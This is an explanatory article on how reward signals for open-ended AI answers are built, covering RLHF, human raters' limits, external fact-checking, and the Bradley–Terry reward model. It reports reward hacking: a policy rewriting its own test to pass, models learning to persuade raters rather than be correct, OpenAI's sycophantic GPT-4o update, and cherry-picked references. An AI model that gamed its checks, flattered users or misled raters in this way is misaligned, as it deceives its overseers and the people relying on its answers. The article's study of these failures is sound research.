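# External verification and learned preference judgements as reward signals for open-ended AI answers

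## Two ways to score an open-ended answer

Companies build a chat assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers train the network to answer questions. They show it good answers to imitate. They also have it write its own answers, then score those answers and adjust the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. This second method is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is the *policy*, and each answer's score is the *reward signal*, or reward.

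The answer to a sum is easy to score by comparing it with the correct one. Much of what people ask an assistant has no single correct answer. A short life of a scientist, an explanation of inflation or a recommendation about a lease could each be written well in many ways. These are *open-ended answers*. To score them, developers have mostly relied on human raters, who say which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from many such verdicts to predict which answers raters would favour. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. More recently, developers have also prompted an ordinary language model to score answers, and a model used this way is called a *model judge*.

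Raters, reward models and model judges can score an answer without looking anything up. The alternative is to check the answer against something outside it, such as retrieved documents, criteria written by experts, or what later happened. The choice matters because training makes the policy better at whatever raises its score.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt drawn from a large set. The policy writes one or more answers, sampling each word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt produces different answers on different tries. A scorer gives each finished answer a number, and the training software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable and answers like the lower-scoring ones less so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in the same way,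 adding that several reward signals feed the score and that their relative weighting shapes the result. A small number of rounds can be enough. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran 60, each with 1,024 prompts and one answer per prompt.

An answer can only be "better-scoring" in comparison with something else. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, uses a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each score. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the update pushes the model toward the first answer with a weight of +0.4, ignores the second, and pushes the model away from the other two with weights of −0.1 and −0.3. Only differences in score affect the update, so it treats two answers with the same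 score alike, however much they differ in other ways.

The reward also usually covers the whole answer, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, a 300-word biography gets a single number, with no indication of which sentences were responsible for it.

Written out, the usual goal of training is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

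Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, so the first term inside the large brackets is the average reward of the policy's answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The developers choose $\beta$, a number that is zero or greater.

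KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely write. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and the policy gives it 0.2, the difference of the natural logarithms is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, that answer needs about 0.23 in extra reward to offset the penalty.

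This second term is the *KL penalty*. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one gives it more room to increase reward. Developers add the penalty because unrestrained training can ruin a model that was already good. Lambert's examples of such damage are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and easy-to-follow reasoning with wildly wrong results. Most RLHF systems still used some version of the penalty in 2026, though not every training run does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta = 0$ the objective makes no reference to the starting model, and Yin and colleagues trained that way. The penalty measures only distance from the starting model. It applies to a shift toward a correct date just as it does to a shift toward a wrong one, so any pressure toward accuracy has to come from $r$.

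### Tasks with a mechanical check

For some tasks, $r$ can be a few lines of code. In the mathematics experiments of Yin and colleagues, each prompt comes with a reference answer, and the reward is 1 if the policy's final answer is equivalent to it and 0 otherwise. For programming, software can check whether the policy's code passes a set of tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

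Even a mechanical check only approximates what the developers want. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an arithmetic puzzle inside a small programming project, where the policy can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. A policy that rewrites the test so that it always passes gets the full reward without solving the puzzle. The approximation is much closer in plain mathematics, where matching the reference answer is nearly the same as getting the problem right.

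A biography can't be checked this way. Two good ones may have almost no sentences in common, one may mention a marriage that the other omits, and a single text can contain thirty true statements and two false ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying a long factual answer, and that using a model as the judge does not solve this, because even the best models struggle to assess such answers reliably. A recommendation is even harder to verify, because whether "take the longer lease" was good advice may depend on things that have not happened yet.

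Preference-based rewards do carry some information about correctness. Yin and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, first on mathematics problems with the mechanical check, then on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model that never saw a reference answer. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the model scored 71.6% before training, 79.8% after the first run and 79.2% after the second. On harder competition problems, the first run did slightly better, 14.3% to 11.7%. It isn't settled why a reward for good conversation improves mathematics this much, but the paper suggests that a strong reward model may itself encode some aspects of correctness. The chat-trained model was far ahead in open-ended conversation, with a win rate of 61.2% against 29.9% on one benchmark, but that benchmark was scored by another language model's preferences, so the result doesn't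 show whether the answers were true.

### Plausibility and external verification

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a (fictional) engineer and gets this:

> Elin Marsh was a Yorkshire bridge engineer, born in 1874. She trained as a surveyor and completed her best-known work, the Calder Lane footbridge, in 1911. She retired in 1932.

Everything in it is right except one date. The bridge opened in 1908.

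A rater using the *plausibility standard* judges this answer by its coherence, its tone and what the rater already believes, without looking anything up. The rater would notice if the answer dated the bridge's completion to 1861, thirteen years before the engineer's birth, or if its closing sentence mentioned crowds crossing the bridge in 1909. They would also notice rambling, evasion and a failure to answer the question. But they would have no reason to doubt 1911, because engineers do complete bridges at 37 and the sentence reads exactly as it would with the correct year.

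*External verification* means judging the answer against material from outside both the answer and the judge. A checker (a person or a program) searches for evidence on each statement in the answer and finds a newspaper notice that the bridge opened in 1908. The checker accepts the statements about the birth, the training and the retirement, but rejects the date of the bridge. Had no notice turned up, the checker could not have told whether the date was right, and had the newspaper misprinted the year, the checker would have rejected a correct answer. A search for sources also does little to establish whether the answer is clear or tells readers what they wanted to know.

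During training, the policy might write two versions of the answer, identical except that one has 1908 and the other 1911. A scorer that has no information about the bridge and looks nothing up has no basis for scoring one above the other, so even over many rounds, training doesn't favour the true date. Training may also do some harm. If a third version says only "in the early twentieth century" and the scorer marks it down for vagueness, training pushes the policy toward naming a year whether or not it has the right one.

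Making the scorer more capable would not be enough to fix this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) argues in terms of information theory that a judge, however capable, cannot recover a distinction that is missing from its input. In the paper's opening example, taken from a real case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had three retrieved passages and replied that they did not allow an answer. A model judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. The reply was fluent and looked properly cautious. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

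Judges can also draw on memory, which is a kind of outside knowledge, though Kumar and colleagues call it "partial and unreliable". A rater who grew up beside the Calder Lane footbridge might know the year, and a language model has learned many facts in pretraining. The two standards therefore differ in degree, and how much memory helps depends heavily on the question.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked model judges whether short answers to factual questions were correct, and let a judge abstain when its confidence was low. They set the confidence threshold so that no more than about 20% of the verdicts given would be wrong. Working from memory, a judge with 8 billion parameters could rule on 59% of the answers to one set of trivia questions, but on only 7% of the answers to a set drawn from real search queries. When the same judge could search the web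 in the doubtful cases, it could rule on 100% and 82%. A larger judge working from memory could rule on 87% of the trivia answers, but on only 14% of the answers to the search queries.

These percentages reflect the judge's confidence as much as its knowledge, since a judge may have the right fact but be too unsure to meet the threshold. In 14% to 29% of cases, searching left the judge less certain than before. A judge given documents must still read them correctly, so even scoring that relies most on external verification involves some judgement.

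### True quality, ratings and the training score

An answer can have more than one score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three, and the distinction is useful well beyond that paper.

True quality, $R^*$, is what the developers actually want, such as correctness. Measuring it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what a person gives in practice, often in a few minutes and with shortcuts and oversights. The training score, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic number that the policy is trained to raise, such as the output of a reward model that imitates the ratings. The answer about Elin Marsh could get a high human rating and a high training score and still contain a false date.

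*Reward hacking* occurs when training exploits a gap between these quantities, so that the reward goes up but the thing it was meant to measure does not. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy (a stand-in reward) leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's average can never lower the average true reward. Across all possible policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, so it gives every behaviour the same score.

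In practice, proxies still work up to a point. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which true quality first improves along with the training score, then declines while the score keeps climbing. This can happen when the starting model's fluent, confident answers are also more often accurate. Rewarding fluency and confidence then partly rewards accuracy at first, but the connection weakens as training finds answers that are more fluent and confident without being more accurate. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It proves that optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty for departing from that policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. This supports using something like the KL penalty, although the penalty does not repair the proxy.

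Human ratings can differ from true quality, even when a reward model imitates those ratings accurately. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT‑4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

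Wen and colleagues tried to measure the same kind of gap in the laboratory. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. With a general-purpose reward model, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The result needs a large caveat, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) after examining the code. They found that the reward model received a question, two possible answers and an argument, but never the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. They also found that the model being trained received a version of the story cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from it.

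When they gave both models the full story, along with a newer policy model and some other fixes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they re-ran only one of the original settings. The missing story also can't fully explain the hacking, because when they used the newer model and withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story did clearly make it possible to learn to answer correctly. The reward model was trained on human preferences and, in effect, applied the plausibility standard until it had the text, so the source of a reward does not by itself determine which standard it applies.

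Training on external verification also requires a score, and a policy can hack that score too. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a policy that answers every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article. Every statement in the article would pass verification, but the policy would be useless.

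## What human raters can and cannot check

The human judgements used to train a reward model carry information about truth only if the raters could tell true answers from false ones. That depends partly on what the raters know and partly on how the job is set up: what the screen shows, what the instructions ask for, how much time raters are paid to spend, and whether they are supposed to look anything up.

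### The rating task

In the simplest version, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and scores each answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used this method in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, with raters hired through the recruitment site Prolific. The raters scored each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using "whatever criteria you think are important". They had to imagine they had sent the prompt themselves and ask how happy they would be with the reply. The full instructions, printed in the paper, included nothing about truth or looking things up. The raters earned 30 pence per pair, and the median pay worked out at more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than about a minute and a half.

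Rating can also be far more demanding. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, which are passages copied from the pages it visited. Their raters compared two such answers to the same question. The rater read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the references supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two for unsupported information, usefulness and coherence, then decided which was more useful overall. Most of these steps were optional in nine tasks out of ten, but a comparison still took ten minutes on average.

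The 56 contractors, most of them graduates, first went through a paid trial. Even so, two of them judging the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. The reward model was trained only on their final verdicts, with "better" and "much better" merged, so most of their work did not affect the policy. If a rater marked a date as unsupported but preferred the answer anyway, training still treated the whole answer, including the date, as the better one. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

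Google pays the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to have people rate answers from its assistant Gemini. Under an earlier guideline, which Android Authority quotes, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported, citing internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, that Google had withdrawn this option. According to a later version of the story, raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google replied that its raters "perform a wide range of tasks" across many products and that their feedback is valuable.

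A rater with no medical training can say whether an explanation of a drug is clear and well organised, but cannot tell whether the dose is right. Raters also need enough time to check an answer. One GlobalLogic rater told the *Guardian* that the timer for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, according to a passage in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, and sometimes more. The *Guardian* spoke to only ten raters, so their experience may not be typical even of Google's contractors.

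Nakano and colleagues deliberately did not require raters of WebGPT's answers to check facts, because they thought independent research would be difficult and subjective. In their main task, a claim counted as *supported* if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They also compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. Because Reddit answers rarely come with references, they removed WebGPT's references for this comparison and told a new group of raters to use a search engine for any claim that was not obvious to them. They considered these results less meaningful, partly because judging an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

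### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know what goes into an overall score. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from four language models and from human writers. One group of raters gave each text an overall score, and a separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself, going off topic, misstating something in the prompt or getting a fact wrong. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score, separately from the others.

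Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered them, but by much less. Four of the ten kinds of error had no visible effect, though these appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, probably too few to measure an effect. Different people marked the errors and gave the scores, so the regression cannot show whether the scoring raters failed to notice false statements or noticed them and did not much mind.

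Under either explanation, training on scores like these would reward a wrong answer more than a refusal when a policy cannot answer a question correctly. This assumes that raters treat "I don't know" much as they treat other refusals. A study of real users suggests that they dislike it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and pick the answer they prefer. They sampled about 5,200 of these comparisons and had the language model GPT-4-Turbo label each answer for 29 properties, including how many minor, moderate and severe errors it contained. They estimated how often people would prefer an answer that was better than its rival on one property and equal on all the others. A result of 50% means the property makes no difference.

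An answer with fewer severe errors than its competitor had a 62.9% chance of winning. The chance was 52.5% for answers with fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for those with fewer minor ones, so users were nearly indifferent to both kinds. Answers that admitted the model's limits did worse in most kinds of conversation. Users who had expressed an opinion preferred answers that supported it.

When choosing between the same answers, GPT-4-Turbo was more sensitive to severe errors, at 76.2%. But it had also labelled the errors, so its choices would tend to agree with the labels even where both were wrong. Four of the authors checked a sample of the labels and accepted 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had found. This problem affects the finding about people less, although mislabelled errors would make any judge look less sensitive than it really is.

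A wrong year for a footbridge would probably count as a minor error. On these figures, correcting it would barely raise an answer's chance of winning a vote.

### Assertive wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked raters about accuracy directly and varied the tone of the answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. They also requested simple or complex language for some answers and gave no special instruction for others. This produced 1,500 answers. They told the raters who looked for factual errors to use Wikipedia or Google.

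The authors also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves, to estimate how many really contained errors. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

| Tone of the answer | Marked by raters | Marked by the authors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters marked fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, while the authors found more. The raters' figure is more than half the authors' for cautious answers, about a fifth for ordinary answers, and about an eleventh for assertive ones.

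The 300 answers were spread over five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to only two or three answers and could easily be chance. The gap between the raters and the authors is much too large to be chance. The authors acknowledge that they are not unbiased judges of their own experiment. They also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Complex language had no comparable effect. Raters found errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

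Pay may partly explain why permission to search, and even an instruction to do it, helped so little. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, which at the same hourly rate means less than three minutes to check both answers for a list of error types. Few people could look up more than a fact or two in that time.

Raters also seem to let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its details. As an attention check in the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false and raters had been told to judge the two separately. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.64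 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a strong correlation of 0.68. It is hard to say how much of this arises because raters like assertiveness and how much because good answers sound assertive. If raters do reward the tone itself, they will score a policy higher when it learns to write more assertively, and they will also notice fewer of its errors. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF. It was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. It is a separate question whether training also makes a policy better at misleading raters.

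### Judging an answer by its sources

If raters have no time to find evidence, the policy can supply it. WebGPT's references were meant to do this, and DeepMind soon tried a stricter version. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) trained a model called GopherCite to accompany each answer with a passage from a web page. Software ensured that the passage matched the page word for word. Raters then answered two questions before choosing the answer they preferred.

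Raters first judged whether the answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply if the question had come up in conversation. They then judged whether the passage *supported* it. The instructions required the passage to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, without further information. An answer that the rater knew to be false did not count as supported.

Raters found that 80% of the answers that GopherCite's best versions gave to short factual questions were both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence put together by people. For questions that needed a longer explanation, the figure was 67%. The reward model's score also helped identify weak answers. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its answer scored lowest, the figures for the rest rose to more than 90% for short factual questions and more than 80%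 for those that needed a longer explanation.

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, often because of a popular misconception. Raters who were shown the quoted passages judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters used lists of known correct and incorrect answers instead, they judged only 22.2% of the same answers both truthful and informative. The original model, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2% on the second measure.

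When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both passages are genuine and relevant, and in a sense they support the answers. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the answers were not literally true, but neither the instructions nor the earlier examples had prepared them for slogans and fiction.

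Better instructions could fix some of this, but not the lack of written evidence for some true claims. Hardly anyone writes a web page to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a policy has nothing to quote in support of that answer. By contrast, plenty of articles debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite got that question right. A reward for supported answers therefore favours claims that somebody has written down. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which is true, but proving it from documents would mean checking every president's occupation.

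A passage may also come from an unreliable page or leave out something important. If a tourist leaflet says that the Calder Lane footbridge opened in 1911, a policy can quote the leaflet accurately and still give the wrong year. A rater who sees only the quoted sentence cannot know that a newspaper reported the opening in 1908. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation by design, because Menick and colleagues gave it only the passage that the raters saw.

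These failures matter more in training than in ordinary library research, because the model rewarded for raters' approval also chooses the evidence they see. Nakano and colleagues say that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references do not fairly reflect the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether making a wish in a dream would help it come true, WebGPT answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought", relying on a source they call highly unreliable.

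Sources can still make answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 did without sources. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to a preference for reliable sources, which came from the search engine's filtering and from instructions that told raters to consider trustworthiness. GopherCite's training did not address unreliable sources in the same way. But the two systems also differ in many other ways, including how they search, so this difference may not be why WebGPT improved and GopherCite did not.

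In both projects, raters had to consider whether the evidence backed the answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred, without being told to consider the evidence. Users cast 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 and tended to favour longer answers and answers with more citations.

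To test whether the content of citations affected votes, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 conversations, and judge whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of each kind to a statistical model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in either kind, on the study's standardised scale, gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

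The irrelevant citations were often hard to spot. Some pages were on a neighbouring topic, and some claims went slightly beyond their source. A user would usually have to read the cited page to notice. Many users probably did not read it, though the study did not track this.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be better in ways that the analysis missed. The language model that compared claims with pages will have made some mistakes. Users also voted for the answer they liked, which need not be the one they thought most accurate. But a reward model trained only on votes like these would probably learn to score an answer higher for an extra citation, largely regardless of whether the citation supported anything.

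### Checking facts with and without an AI assistant

All of these raters had to consider more than accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people check facts when that is their only task. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with special training in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the team used the majority verdict as the correct answer.

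The raters being tested came from Prolific. The researchers chose them for general competence and did not require them to be good at checking facts. Each rater saw the user's prompt, Gemini's answer and the sentence to check, and did their own research online. The researchers counted verdicts of "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and "can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

In the first round, 475 people took part, spending about 2.4 minutes on each sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a few raters make, but not mistakes that most of them share.

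A 500-word answer has perhaps 25 sentences. At 2.4 minutes each, checking them all would take an hour, four times as long as the 15-minute timer at GlobalLogic. A single rater working at that speed would still get about a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

#### Sending the hard sentences to people

Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It splits each sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each claim, picks out useful quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the human raters.

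Repeating the process also gave a measure of confidence. If 30 of 40 usable outputs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.75. The verdict was usually right when the outputs nearly all agreed, but often wrong when they were divided.

The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, which is about 30 more sentences. Accuracy across all the sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The true benefit may be slightly smaller, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on these same sentences and did not test it on new ones.

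#### Evidence and verdicts

New groups of about 72 raters each then worked on the hard sentences. Some groups saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw the quotations it had selected, or its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group had no help from the AI.

Overall, only one kind of help made raters significantly more accurate than working alone, and that was the search results together with the selected quotations. The reason becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

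| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other averages. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but much worse than people with no help when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call this *over-reliance*, and it happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

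When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict alone lowered raters' accuracy somewhat, but the drop was not statistically significant. It became significant when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score. Raters may have been judging the fact-check itself by how plausible it seemed. An explanation with sources and a conclusion looks finished, and checking whether the sources support it takes effort.

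Raters who see quotations without a conclusion have to reach their own. The quotations can also be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and misread it. The researchers suggest both explanations but did not test them separately. It probably also helps that this evidence came from a separate checker. In WebGPT and GopherCite, the evidence came from the model whose answer was being judged, and training rewarded that model for persuading raters.

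Neither search results without selected quotations nor a form of debate changed raters' accuracy much. In the debate, raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. They avoided over-relying on the AI, but they also gained nothing when it was right. There was a lot to read, and the researchers suspect that some raters ignored it.

In another test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this did not help much either. Unassisted raters went from 67.3% to 68.9% on the hard sentences, a difference that could be chance. They did improve on the sentences the AI got wrong, from about 61% to 67%, but the offer did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

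#### What practice changed

For their best result, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who had the search results and quotations. On the 280 hard sentences, these raters' majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time. Using that verdict wherever the AI was unsure raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the same method with unassisted raters.

It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the evidence. The unassisted ratings were collected in the first round, and the later experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. As the researchers point out, many of the raters therefore had more practice.

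A further round with the same pool of raters allowed a fairer comparison. Individual raters working without help were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI with an unassisted majority vote gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding the search results and quotations made no real difference (90.5%). Practised raters may have been finding the same evidence themselves.

Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, now lowered their individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As people got better at the task, deferring to an AI that was often wrong could lower their accuracy more.

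Even with practice, people's majority verdict reached 85.8% on the full set, below the AI's 87.7%, so they improved the combined result only by taking over the sentences on which the AI was unsure. These figures are for single sentences, which the researchers chose because reliable correct verdicts are easier to obtain for them than for whole answers. A rater giving a preference judgement must check two whole answers and then decide how much a wrong date should count against the better explanation.

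## How comparisons become a learned reward, and what training on it does

Raters only judge which of two answers is better, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, including those no rater has seen. Developers usually turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons.

### From verdicts to rewards

Suppose every answer has a positive strength, and an answer's chance of beating its rival is its share of their combined strength. An answer with strength 3 would then beat an answer with strength 1 three times out of four. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, gives

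$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

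The reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs $r(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs in which a rater preferred an answer $y_w$ to an answer $y_l$, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the preferred answer has a clearly higher reward and large when the order is wrong. If the rewards differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores higher and 1.31 when it scores lower.

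Now suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. If $d$ is A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which means

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the vote. In this ideal case, the difference in reward depends only on how the votes split, so it may not reflect how much better the winner is. If 99% of raters slightly prefer the answer with tidier paragraphs, that answer's reward is 4.6 higher. If one answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug and only half the raters choose the other, both answers get the same reward.

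### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Raters compare two answers about the Calder Lane footbridge. One states flatly that the bridge opened in 1911, which is wrong. The other says that it probably opened in 1908, which is correct. Raters who notice the error choose the wrong answer only 10% of the time, perhaps because they like its style. Raters who don't notice choose it 70% of the time, because it sounds more certain. If 20% of raters notice, the wrong answer's share of the votes and its lead in reward are

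$$p=0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.7=0.58,\qquad d=\log\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx0.32$$

The wrong answer earns the higher reward, even though nine out of ten raters who knew the truth voted for it.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 votes, the correct answer has about a 4% chance of winning a majority by luck. With 10,000 votes it has practically none, so the extra labels only make the reward model more likely to rank the wrong answer higher. Asking five raters about each pair and keeping only the majority verdict increases the wrong answer's lead. If each rater independently has the same 20% chance of noticing the error, the wrong answer wins 65% of the verdicts, and its lead in learned reward grows to 0.61.

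Better checking makes the wrong answer win less often. If a share $q$ of raters notice the error, the wrong answer wins a share $0.7-0.6q$ of the comparisons, which falls below half once more than a third of raters notice. If half notice, it wins 40%, and the correct answer's learned reward is higher by 0.41.

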